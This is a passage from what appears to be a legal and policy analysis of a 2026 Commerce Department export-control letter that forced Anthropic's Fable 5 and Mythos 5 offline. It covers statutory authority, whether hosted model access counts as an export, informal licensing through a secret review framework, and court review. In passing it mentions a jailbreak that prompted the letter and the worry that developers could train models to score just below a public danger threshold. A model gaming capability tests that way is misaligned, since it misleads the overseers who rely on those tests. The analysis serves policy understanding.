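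The second answer is that the agencies identify kinds of technology, not individual products. If they had already identified advanced AI with dangerous cyber abilities, Commerce would not need a new process each time a lab released a model. Kessler's testimony would then be consistent with the statute, since the review would have happened earlier. This is probably Commerce's best argument, but it works only if an earlier identification covered these models. BIS was studying AI in 2020, but that is not enough, because studying a field comes before identifying which of its technologies are essential to national security.

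The § 4817 process excludes certain critical technologies that other controls already cover, and ECCN 4E091 was still in the regulations in June. If the two models' weights met that entry's threshold, and if this made them critical technologies under the foreign investment law, § 4817 would not have applied to them. Commerce would then have been using a power for uncontrolled technologies on weights already covered by a listed control that it had chosen not to enforce.

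Lutnick may have cited both authorities so that each would make up for the other's weakness. Section 744.22(b) needs no interagency process, and § 4817 is not limited to particular countries. But Commerce can rely on § 4817 only if the agencies had identified the technology beforehand. Otherwise, it has to defend the worldwide requirement under § 744.22(b) alone.

### Whether either power reaches beyond items and exports

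Both authorities apply only where Commerce already has jurisdiction. Section 744.22(b) covers an "item subject to the EAR", and § 4817 covers the export, reexport or in-country transfer of "technology". Neither provision changes what those words mean. If a model's weights are technology or software, Commerce can issue a letter requiring a licence to send them to Ireland. But Commerce cannot treat a customer's prompts as an export of the model just by citing military intelligence, if they would not otherwise be one.

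Commerce's strongest textual reply is that ECRA tells the President to impose controls "without regard to the nature of the underlying transaction". Anthropic therefore could not escape a control by calling its product a subscription or a service. But the same sentence refers to controls over the export, reexport or transfer "of items", and its examples are purchase orders, joint ventures and other business arrangements. The provision still requires an export, whatever the company calls the transaction.

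Congress used different language when it wanted to regulate more than exports. Section 4813(d) requires US persons to get a licence for certain work connected with nuclear explosives, missiles, and chemical or biological weapons. It covers "other activities" and services, and even items not otherwise subject to control under the statute. Section 4813(e) lets Commerce send individual notices about such activities. The two provisions Lutnick cited contain no similar language.

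Commerce could make a narrower argument, that the letter was valid for the weights and for foreign staff who handled them, and that Anthropic chose to shut off everyone else. On its face, the letter required a licence for exports of two models and did not declare that every prompt was an export. The second letter makes this defence difficult, because Commerce wrote in it that Anthropic would no longer need a licence to export Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Those organisations were presumably getting access to the model and not copies of its weights, so Commerce seems to have treated access as an export all along.

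Commerce had a power that would have covered some hosted access without an export. Section 744.6 of the EAR restricts US persons' support for certain military-intelligence users as well as for weapons programmes, according to a Bureau of Industry and Security summary. If Anthropic knew that an account belonged to the GRU, it could need a licence to keep serving that account even though its weights never moved. Because the section covers support for particular kinds of users, it gives no basis for cutting off a bank in Toronto.

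The table applies the three powers to the first three test cases, on the assumption that the lab's weights are technology.

| Case | Risk of diversion, § 744.22(b) | Emerging technology, § 4817(b)(1) | Support by US persons, § 744.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The lab copies its weights to Ireland | Licence possible if BIS finds an unacceptable risk | Licence possible if the agencies have identified the technology | Only if the lab is supporting a covered user or weapons programme |
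| (b) A foreign engineer opens the weights in San Francisco | Same, though the risk may be hard to show for a vetted employee | Same | Same |
| (c) A developer in Canada sends prompts | Probably not, because the lab exports no model | Probably not, for the same reason | Same, even without an export |

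## How letters to single companies come to work as law

The June 12 letter bound only Anthropic, so other developers could serve foreign customers as before, and Commerce withdrew it after 18 days. But a company may follow a standard imposed on another company if it expects the government to impose the same standard on it next.

### What the claim means

An order to one company works as law for others if they change their behaviour because they expect officials to hold them to the same standard. Lawyers call this de facto law, meaning law in practice but not in form. The other companies have to know roughly what the government wants and believe that it could and would act against them too. They can go on believing this after the government withdraws the order. The order does not have to be officially published, as long as other companies find out what it says. Bloomberg, for example, published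 the June 12 letter within four days.

A letter to one company can come to work as law for others in three ways. It can deter other companies, which may agree to officials' requests because they fear getting letters of their own. The government's settlement with the first company can set the standard if other companies accept its terms. Commerce can also try out a restriction on one company before making it a rule for everyone.

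All three claims are about why companies act, so showing that a company did what officials wanted is not enough to prove them. For example, a developer might let the government test its model because it had always planned to, rather than because of a letter to Anthropic.

### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the June 12 letter, President Trump set out a voluntary approach in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). He gave several agencies 60 days to design a framework for reviewing powerful models before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber abilities. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give officials access to it, and work with them to choose "trusted partners" to receive it early.

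Under the order, officials can have the model for up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners. Many summaries describe this as 30 days before public release, but the public could wait longer because Trump set no limit on how long the partners might have the model to themselves.

Trump also wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the administration's later actions a "stark contradiction" of the order. That is fair as a criticism of policy, but the June 12 letter did not legally breach the order, because the clause only limits what the order itself authorises and Lutnick relied on ECRA. Trump also preserved agencies' existing statutory powers and stated that the order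 creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that major developers may decline to take part in a voluntary system. Trump gave BIS no role in the framework, and Commerce is only consulted, through its standards institute. But BIS can still send letters, so a developer that fears receiving one has a reason to take part.

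### "Tools at our disposal"

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, made that connection on 14 July, when he testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about his agency's budget. His prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), requested $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million, and did not mention the Anthropic order. Committee members raised the order in their questions.

Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about reports that a warning from Amazon's chief executive had led to the letter. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler replied, according to S&P Global. He said BIS had acted on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that assessing models was the job of CAISI, Commerce's AI testing centre.

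Kessler defended the lack of interagency review by comparing is-informed letters with licence applications. He said the State, Defense and Energy Departments review applications but do not have to sign off on the letters. His comparison does not address the separate interagency process that ECRA requires for emerging technologies.

Representative Ami Bera then asked whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward "voluntarily". According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of a model whose developer doesn't follow the path in the June executive order, and that companies now know this.

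A month after Commerce used BIS's powers on Anthropic, the official who runs BIS told Congress that those powers gave companies a reason to join a voluntary programme. This is the best evidence of deterrence from the government's side, but it shows only what he expected companies to conclude, not whether they concluded it or acted on it.

The law firm HSF Kramer told clients that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky to stay out of the framework. It also suggested that companies facing similar action consider whether negotiating would bring faster and better results than suing, as it seemed to have done for Anthropic. This advice doesn't show what any lab decided. But if companies follow it, courts will have few chances to test Commerce's power, and the threat will remain effective even if its legal basis is weak.

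An earlier episode suggests that a letter may not always be necessary. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that before June, officials considered export controls because Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos. Anthropic revoked the company's access, and the administration held off on controls. Duncan does not report whether Anthropic knew that officials were considering them, so it is unclear whether the threat of controls led Anthropic to revoke access.

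### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's next release is the main evidence of how another developer behaved after the June 12 letter. According to The Information, chief executive Sam Altman told staff on June 24, while Fable 5 was still offline, that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners at the government's request.

Two White House offices that deal with cybersecurity and science policy, not the Commerce Department, asked OpenAI to limit its next model release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

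OpenAI released the model on 26 June to around 20 companies. Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the companies' participation. According to Quartz (2026), Altman wrote in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, used milder language, stating that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". The difference matters because an official who approves each customer does much the same job as a licensing officer.

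OpenAI also criticized the arrangement, writing that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch. On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release, according to an Axios report that the Center for American Progress quotes.

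These accounts show that OpenAI changed its plans because the government asked, but not that it agreed because of what had happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress considers it "certain" that OpenAI took note of the export controls. That is hard to doubt, but OpenAI could have noticed the threat and still had other reasons for cooperating. It said it was helping the administration develop the framework and saw the preview as the strongest path to a wide release.

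Cooperation was also growing before the letter. In April, Anthropic chose to limit an early version of Mythos to selected partners. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let the government test their models. The June 12 letter very probably made it harder for OpenAI to refuse, but whether OpenAI would have refused without the letter is unknown.

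### A settlement that others might copy

Anthropic's commitments of 30 June, which included early government access to future models, look like a template for other developers. Spencer Fane expects government evaluation before release to become standard and describes staged access as "quietly becoming the norm".

But the order of events counts against this theory. OpenAI began its limited preview four days before the settlement, so it cannot have been copying the settlement's terms. Trump had already described early government access and trusted partners four weeks before the settlement. It is more likely that Anthropic's settlement borrowed from the executive order than that OpenAI borrowed from Anthropic.

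Other companies would also struggle to copy terms they cannot read in full. Anthropic published its own account of its commitments to the Commerce Department, but Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms remain undisclosed.

One part of Anthropic's settlement could still become a standard for the whole industry. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, modelled on the one security teams use for software flaws. That would happen if officials began using the scale to decide which jailbreaks justify an order, but there is no evidence yet that they have.

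Anthropic also changed its privacy policy during the dispute to say that it may collect customers' citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer, which presumes it did so to comply with the order. The change could make it easier for Anthropic to obey a similar order without shutting out all its customers. But Anthropic is the company that received the letter, so its change isn't evidence that other companies have done the same.

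### A letter that comes before a rule

BIS has used letters this way for chips. It sent one to Nvidia in August 2022 and issued general controls on advanced chips that October. Kessler told the July hearing that something similar would happen with AI models. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that he described the Anthropic restrictions as a step towards objective standards across government. Asked whether the administration would set public rules for the whole industry, he said, "I think that's going to happen."

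Kessler was less enthusiastic when Representative Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. He replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

BIS has turned letters about chips into rules, but by early December 2026 it had not issued a rule restricting access to AI models, so that step is still a prediction. Letters do not always lead to rules, since BIS withdrew its 2025 letters about chip-design software. A developer that redesigns its service around the June 12 letter may be preparing for a rule that BIS will not issue.

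### The unpublished framework

The framework under Executive Order 14409 is the closest thing to a general standard for releasing these models, but the White House has kept it private. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that an official said the framework was complete by the 1 August deadline but would not say what it contained. White House staff went over it with companies on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. The order did not require the framework to be published.

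Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the companies that reviewed the White House's AI model evaluation framework. The next day, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework would exempt lower-cost "open" models. Yet Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview largely left out open-source developers. A small developer may therefore be exempt but unable to check whether its model qualifies.

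In September, a coalition from the left and right called for the framework's terms to be published. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in October that the terms were still secret and that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. No public version had appeared by early December.

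Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, argues in its August article that the administration's steps amount to de facto licensing. He concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that together they let the administration decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it. Those are the main decisions a licensing authority makes. The threat of export controls takes the place of a legal duty to apply.

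Conner worries most that a president could favour one company by clearing its model while holding back a rival's, and that nobody outside would know. He presents this as a hypothetical and accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

"De facto licensing" describes the release of GPT-5.6 fairly well, since OpenAI waited for approval. The term is harder to apply to the framework itself, because ignoring the framework is not in itself illegal and outsiders cannot tell how its terms work in practice. The secrecy also makes Conner's claim hard to test, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company submits its model out of fear or because it finds the terms attractive.

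### Twelve questions from Congress

By 18 June, two Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, had seen that the order might affect other companies. In a letter that day, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026), they asked Lutnick how developers could judge whether their systems might face similar restrictions. They also offered a classified meeting if necessary.

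Commerce does not appear to have published a reply by the members' deadline of 26 June or since, though it may have answered privately. Some information has become public in other ways.

| Questions | What the members asked | What has become public |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Which powers Commerce used, and whether it followed the process for emerging technologies | Lutnick's letter names the powers; Kessler said there was no interagency review |
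| 3–4 | What facts and tests supported the finding of risk, and who prepared them | Kessler pointed to CAISI, but officials have released no test results |
| 5 | Whether rival models had similar abilities and faced the same tests | An unnamed official said that rivals fell short of Mythos, without giving results |
| 6–7 | When officials first raised concerns, and whether Anthropic got the facts and a chance to respond | Conflicting accounts from the two sides |
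| 8–11 | What criteria applied to lifting the requirement, restoring access or granting a licence, and who would decide | Lutnick listed Anthropic's commitments when he withdrew the requirement, but gave no general criteria |
| 12 | Whether other developers had received or would receive such letters, and whether a general control would go through public rulemaking | Kessler expects public rules for the industry, but gave no date |

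The last question matters most to other developers. Is-informed letters are usually private, so another lab could have received one without its competitors knowing.

### Fairness and predictability

Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained at the July hearing that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters instead of open rules that apply equally to everyone. His complaint is about both fairness and predictability.

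One objection is that Commerce unfairly restricted one company's models but not its rivals', without publishing a comparison. Anthropic's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon makes this look worse. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials were more interested in punishing the company than worried about the model. Commerce could easily have answered that suspicion if it had published criteria.

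Such orders are hard to predict because Anthropic seems to have done much of what the government wanted beforehand. The United States and Britain both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to the think tank CEPA. If so, a developer cannot rely on early testing to protect it from an order three days after launch. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that a company cannot plan around a standard it cannot see, and that companies may stop sharing information if what they disclose can lead to enforcement. Kessler hoped deterrence would support the voluntary framework, but it could then weaken it.

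Customers have the same problem and less information. Spencer Fane notes that Commerce imposed and lifted the controls without consulting the businesses that depended on the models. The firm advises buyers to ask AI suppliers whether they face a pending or threatened BIS letter, and to agree in advance on who pays if a model becomes unavailable.

Foreign competitors have used the uncertainty in their marketing. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the Japanese lab Sakana advertised a model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". It also treats the Chinese lab Z.ai's release of an open model as a response to the order, which came a day earlier. The order may have influenced how Z.ai advertised the model, but Z.ai could hardly have developed it overnight. The article's claim of a lasting loss of trust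 is a forecast.

### The case for acting by letter

The administration can reply that a letter to one company is not law for other developers, who can ignore it without breaking any rule. Since 30 June, even Anthropic has not needed a licence under its letter. Enforcement is partly meant to make others more careful. A fine for one exporter does this too, and few people would call the fine a new law. But the comparison is weaker here because a fine normally punishes a breach of a rule that others can read.

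Speed is also a good argument for using letters. Commerce sent its letter about a day after hearing of the jailbreak, while a regulation can take months. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose the controls, accept that a model as capable as Mythos could give a hostile actor real advantages against banks and infrastructure if its safeguards failed. A government that believed this was happening could not reasonably wait for public comments.

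Some secrecy is justified too. Publishing the details of a working jailbreak would help attackers, and a public test for dangerous abilities might let a developer train its model to score just below the threshold. The Atlantic Council article accepts that parts of the testing may have to stay classified. It calls on the government to publish the criteria that expose a company to restrictions, which would not require revealing how anyone got past a safeguard.

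Finally, officials may need experience with individual cases before they can write a sensible rule. BIS instead chose a detailed numerical threshold in advance for its entry on model weights, and the next administration never enforced it. Leicht takes a charitable view of such improvisation in *Locked Down*, describing the government's recent moves on AI as "neither Machiavellian nor malicious" and often just hurried.

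These arguments support sending the first letter quickly and keeping some information about the threat confidential. They are less convincing as a defence of Commerce's conduct afterwards. Commerce no longer faced an emergency after 30 June, but by December it had still not published criteria for sending another such letter.

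## Whether a court can settle the question

A company that thinks a federal agency has exceeded its powers can usually ask a court to set the agency's action aside, but Congress removed the usual way of doing so for export controls. The one reported lawsuit against the June 12 letter ended before a judge ruled, so no court has decided whether weights are technology or whether hosted access is an export.

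### What § 4821 removes

Companies normally challenge agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs how agencies make decisions and lets people harmed by a decision contest it. Under the APA, a court can overturn a decision that is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's powers or skips a required procedure.

Section 4821 of ECRA, set out in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), exempts functions under the statute from most of the APA, including its provisions on public comment and judicial review. Two exceptions concern penalty proceedings, and neither covers a letter requiring a licence. The 1979 export act had a similar exemption, which the National Academies described as unique among the major export control statutes of its time.

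Section 4821 also requires the President to notify two congressional committees before amending the EAR. A letter to one company does not amend the regulations, so Commerce apparently did not even have to notify the committees in June.

A company can still bring two kinds of claim: that Commerce acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the powers Congress gave it, or that it violated the Constitution. But a court could strike down a letter on constitutional grounds without deciding what counts as an export. For example, if Anthropic proved that Commerce was punishing it for its views, or should have heard its side first, the judge would not need to classify the weights.

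### The test in Esquel

The leading case on *ultra vires* claims under ECRA is *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (Katsas, 2022), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Changji Esquel runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang. Commerce put it on the Entity List in 2020 for using forced labour. The company denied using forced labour and argued that ECRA's provision on the list refers to a policy on threats such as terrorism and weapons proliferation, and that this policy does not mention human rights.

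To win, the company had to satisfy three conditions:

1. The statute rules out ordinary review only by implication, not expressly.
2. The company has no other procedure for getting its claim reviewed.
3. The agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory".

The court decided the case on the third condition. It found no clear ban on listing human rights abusers and held that paragraph (a)(16) of ECRA, a general power to take other necessary action, comfortably covered the listing. It also deferred to the government on foreign affairs and national security. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, compared the company's claim to "a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

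Several objections to the June 12 letter would be weak under this test. The argument that Lutnick's order did not cover "specific exports" relies on a regulation, § 744.22(b), and Katsas doubted that *ultra vires* review extends to an agency's breach of its own regulations. He also refused to examine whether Commerce had explained its decision or supported it with enough facts, so Lutnick's failure to give evidence of the risk would matter little.

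The statute itself requires agencies to identify a technology first (§ 4817), but Commerce has an arguable reading of that requirement. The Berman Amendment, which ECRA incorporates, is closer to a specific prohibition, though it is far from clear that a hosted model counts as informational material.

The argument that a prompt exports nothing is stronger, because ECRA itself defines "export". But the definition lists what the term "includes", so Commerce can argue that Congress did not clearly exclude remote access. Paragraph (a)(16) also gives Commerce some support, though less than it did in *Esquel*, where nobody disputed that the government was restricting exports.

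The decision also weakens the argument based on the House's Remote Access Security Act. Esquel's lawyers cited a pending bill that would have added human rights to the relevant policy as evidence that Commerce did not yet have the power. The court answered that a bill may only resolve a dispute, and that an unenacted bill creates no clear legal command.

A victory for Commerce under this test would settle little, and much less than a victory for the company. A judge could uphold a letter because the government's reading of "export" was not plainly wrong, without deciding that it was right.

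### What Loper Bright changes

For 40 years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. This might seem to help an AI lab, since much of its case depends on unclear wording.

The Supreme Court based *Loper Bright* on the APA's instruction that courts decide questions of law, and § 4821 exempts Commerce's functions under ECRA from that instruction. *Esquel* had already described *ultra vires* review as more favourable to agencies than *Chevron* was. Ending *Chevron* therefore widened the gap between judicial review in ordinary cases and in export control cases. A year after *Loper Bright*, in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*, the Supreme Court again stressed how narrow *ultra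 vires* review is.

A lab could still use *Loper Bright* to attack part of *Esquel*'s reasoning. The D.C. Circuit gave little weight to omissions from ECRA, partly because it presumed that Congress leaves unresolved questions to agencies. That presumption is now harder to defend. But the court's deference on national security had a separate basis, which *Loper Bright* did not remove.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

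Legion LegalTech sued the United States on 23 June 2026 in the federal district court in Washington (*Legion LegalTech v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). The company is based in San Jose and makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. It is American, but its developers include Canadians who work from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Those developers fit case (c), the developer in Canada who sends prompts to a model in the United States.

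The company said it had lost its main development tool overnight. Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* quotes the complaint as calling the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", on the grounds that AI advances too fast for a company that falls behind to catch up. Lutnick was among the defendants, but Anthropic was not a party to the suit.

Legion alleged that the order exceeded ECRA, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and the APA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Section 4821 was an obvious obstacle to the APA claim. The ECRA claim would have had to pass the test in *Esquel*. The IEEPA claim depended on the protection for informational materials, so Legion would have had to show that it clearly covered a hosted model.

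Legion also argued in its complaint that no export classification (ECCN) covers access to a cloud-hosted model, TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports. That is correct, but BIS can still send a letter requiring a licence for an item without an ECCN, so Legion had to show as well that its developers had not received any item.

Legion asked the court to vacate the order and planned to seek a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped Commerce from enforcing the letter during the case. It dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* names three of the firm's lawyers as Legion's counsel. The firm's criticism of Commerce's letters, including their lack of criteria and appeal rights, is therefore not disinterested, though it may still be right.

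### Standing

A federal court can hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. Legion's loss of the model was a concrete injury, and vacating the letter would probably have led Anthropic to restore access.

Causation was harder to show, because Anthropic, not Commerce, cut Legion off. Legion's best argument on the merits, that prompting is not an export, made causation even harder to show. If that argument is right, the letter never required Anthropic to block Canadian developers, and the government could blame Anthropic for misreading it.

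Legion anticipated the problem by stating in its complaint that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had obeyed under threat of enforcement. Courts accept that the government causes an injury when it coerces someone else into inflicting it, as the Supreme Court explained in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). Lutnick's reported remark to Amodei that taking the models offline was the goal would also have helped Legion. Legion probably had standing when it sued.

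### Mootness

A plaintiff also needs a live dispute throughout the case. Commerce withdrew the licence requirement a week after Legion sued, and Legion's developers regained access to Fable 5 the next day. The court then had no order to vacate. A case in this position is normally moot, meaning that the court must dismiss it without deciding who was right.

Courts make an exception to mootness when a defendant stops the disputed conduct voluntarily. Otherwise an agency could withdraw an order whenever it was sued and reissue it after the case ended. The government must make it "absolutely clear" that the conduct could not reasonably be expected to recur, a standard the Supreme Court applied in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000).

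Legion could have answered the government's mootness argument by citing Lutnick's letter of 30 June, in which he reserved the right to reconsider, and Kessler's later testimony about "tools at our disposal". Commerce could have replied that it withdrew the requirement because Anthropic had improved its safeguards, not to escape a lawsuit, and that any new letter would concern different facts. Its talks with Anthropic had begun before Legion sued, which supports that reply.

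Another exception covers conduct that is "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The conduct must end too quickly for a court to finish the case, and the same plaintiff must reasonably expect to face it again. A licence requirement that lasts 18 days is easily short enough. Whether Legion would be affected again is less certain. According to Gizmodo, Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked who could say that the government would not do this to "another company, like OpenAI". An order against OpenAI would help Legion's argument only if Legion depended on OpenAI's models.

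Legion's decision to drop the case meant that the court never ruled on either exception.

### The supply-chain suits

Anthropic has obtained rulings in its separate dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated the company a "supply chain risk" under two procurement statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

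| Government action | Route to court | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 letter under ECRA | *Ultra vires* and constitutional claims only | Legion dropped its suit, with no ruling |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | APA and constitutional claims | Anthropic won in August |
| Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Petition to the D.C. Circuit | Anthropic lost in September and sought a rehearing |

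Under ordinary review, a court can examine an agency's records and reasons, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did in the § 3252 case, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The judge found that a four-page memorandum contained the Pentagon's entire rationale. She held that Anthropic did not fit the statutory definition, which concerns sabotage by an adversary, and that Hegseth had skipped required steps. She also found the stated reasons implausible and apparently pretextual. Under *Esquel*, a court would not have examined Commerce's reasons for the June 12 letter in this way.

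Anthropic also won under § 558 of the APA, which forbids agencies from issuing orders outside their authority, but section 4821 excludes that provision too. The judge rejected Anthropic's *ultra vires* claim. That rejection is weak evidence of how a court would rule in a future export case, because the claim concerned the President's constitutional powers and Anthropic had barely developed it.

The D.C. Circuit reached the merits of the other designation through a different procedure. The procurement law behind that designation lets a company petition the court within 60 days of receiving notice of an exclusion, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Katsas again wrote the opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and one judge dissented. The majority found that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority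 under the statute or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

The main legal difference is therefore that Congress allowed ordinary court review of one designation and created a special route for review of the other, while ECRA provides neither. But § 4821 is only part of the explanation. The California court also ruled for Anthropic on free speech and due process grounds, and a company could bring such claims against Commerce. The Pentagon was still defending its designation when the court ruled, whereas Commerce withdrew its letter within weeks.

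### Cases that could produce a ruling

A company denied a licence would have a lasting injury, so its suit would be less likely to become moot. Anthropic could apply for a licence to serve a Canadian customer while maintaining that it didn't need one, and sue if BIS refused. Section 4821 would still apply, so the court would ask only whether Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers.

An enforcement action is more likely to produce a direct answer. If prosecutors charged a lab with exporting a model without a licence, they would have to prove that it had exported something. Section 4821 does not prevent a defendant from disputing that, and the judge would have to interpret the statute. *Loper Bright* would matter more here, and so would the rule that courts resolve serious doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

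Officials other than prosecutors can also bring an export case to court. In January 2026, for example, the Justice Department (2026) filed a civil complaint seeking forfeiture of property that it said was involved in export violations. If the Commerce Department sought a civil penalty instead, an administrative law judge might first hear the case within that department.

Few labs would volunteer to be the test case, and Anthropic shut off two models rather than risk criminal penalties. Even a prosecution might not settle the issue. Violating ECRA is a crime only if the violation is wilful, so a jury could acquit a company that honestly believed it needed no licence. The government might also prosecute someone who carried a copy of the weights abroad, which would leave undecided whether hosted access is controlled.

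A renewed letter is the most realistic route to a quick ruling. It would show that the conduct can recur, and its recipient would have clearer standing than a customer. The timing is tight but possible, since Anthropic won a preliminary injunction against the § 3252 designation 17 days after suing. Anthropic could also sue again in California, where *Esquel* is not binding.

However, a court can refuse an emergency order without deciding the legal question. Stagg, P.C. (2017), the law firm that challenged the State Department's weapons regulations, told the Supreme Court that the trial judge had assumed the restriction was unconstitutional but denied an injunction on national security grounds, and that the appeals court had affirmed without considering whether the firm was likely to win. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit likewise refused to suspend the § 4713 designation, contrasting a "relatively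 contained risk of financial harm" to one company with the military's needs during an active conflict.

Whether a court could settle the question would also depend on the wording of a new letter. If Commerce stated that giving a foreign customer hosted access is an export, a court would face a question of law that does not depend on secret evidence or a particular jailbreak. If Commerce again required a licence only to export a named "model", the government could defend the letter as a control on weights and leave undecided whether prompting a hosted model is an export.

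## Proposals for a written definition

Congress or BIS could answer much of the question in writing instead of waiting for a court. A complete answer would specify which models need a licence and whether the licence is for sending the weights abroad, giving foreigners access to the model, or providing particular outputs. Most proposals cover only some of these points.

### The Remote Access Security Act

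The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to the Congressional Record. Its sponsor, the New York Republican Mike Lawler, wanted to stop Chinese companies from using restricted American chips through the cloud. In a statement on Capitol Releases, he said that under current law, "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items".

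In the version that the House passed, the U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* would add "remote access" to ECRA alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Remote access would occur when:

1. a foreign person gets access to an item under US export jurisdiction;
2. the access is through a network, such as the internet or a cloud service;
3. the person is somewhere other than where the item is; and
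4. the Commerce Secretary determines that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

The definition would cover a hosted model, although it does not mention AI. The model runs on servers, which are commodities whatever the legal status of the weights, so a foreign customer who sends a prompt is using at least one item. Once the Secretary had made the finding, Commerce could require a licence for the developer in Canada.

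The bill could also affect the foreign engineer in San Francisco, because the definition is not limited to people abroad. If she opens weights stored on a server in Virginia, she has remote access to them. Commerce would no longer have to prove a release, and the lab could not avoid the requirement by arguing that weights are object code. The bill would not change the rules for the content of a model's answers or for copying weights to Ireland, which is already an export if weights are an item.

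Passing the bill would not have made the June 12 letter valid as Lutnick wrote it. The bill leaves § 4817, the emerging-technology provision, unchanged, and BIS would still have to amend § 744.22(b), which covers only exports, reexports and transfers. But the bill would let Commerce notify a single company that it needs a licence to provide remote access, and it sets no criteria for the Secretary's finding. Commerce would have to inform two congressional committees about planned regulations on remote access, but not about letters. Commerce would therefore have a clear power over hosted models, but a lab could not determine from the bill whether its own model was likely to need a licence.

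The main objection to the bill, raised in Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, is that it could significantly disrupt cloud companies, because they have understood for nearly twenty years that providing computing power is not an export. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, the bill could apply to both software and infrastructure services, but the need for a finding by the Secretary suggests that it would not affect all of them. This should reassure companies selling accounting software more than AI labs.

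An earlier version, which the House passed in the previous U.S. Congress, was more tightly drafted. It covered only items on the Commerce Control List and gave examples of dangerous uses, such as training certain AI models.

### The Senate's narrower version

Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced their own bill in December 2025. McCormick's office gives a similar reason for it in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), that ECRA does not explicitly address remote access. But the Senate text, the U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), would have almost no effect on hosted models.

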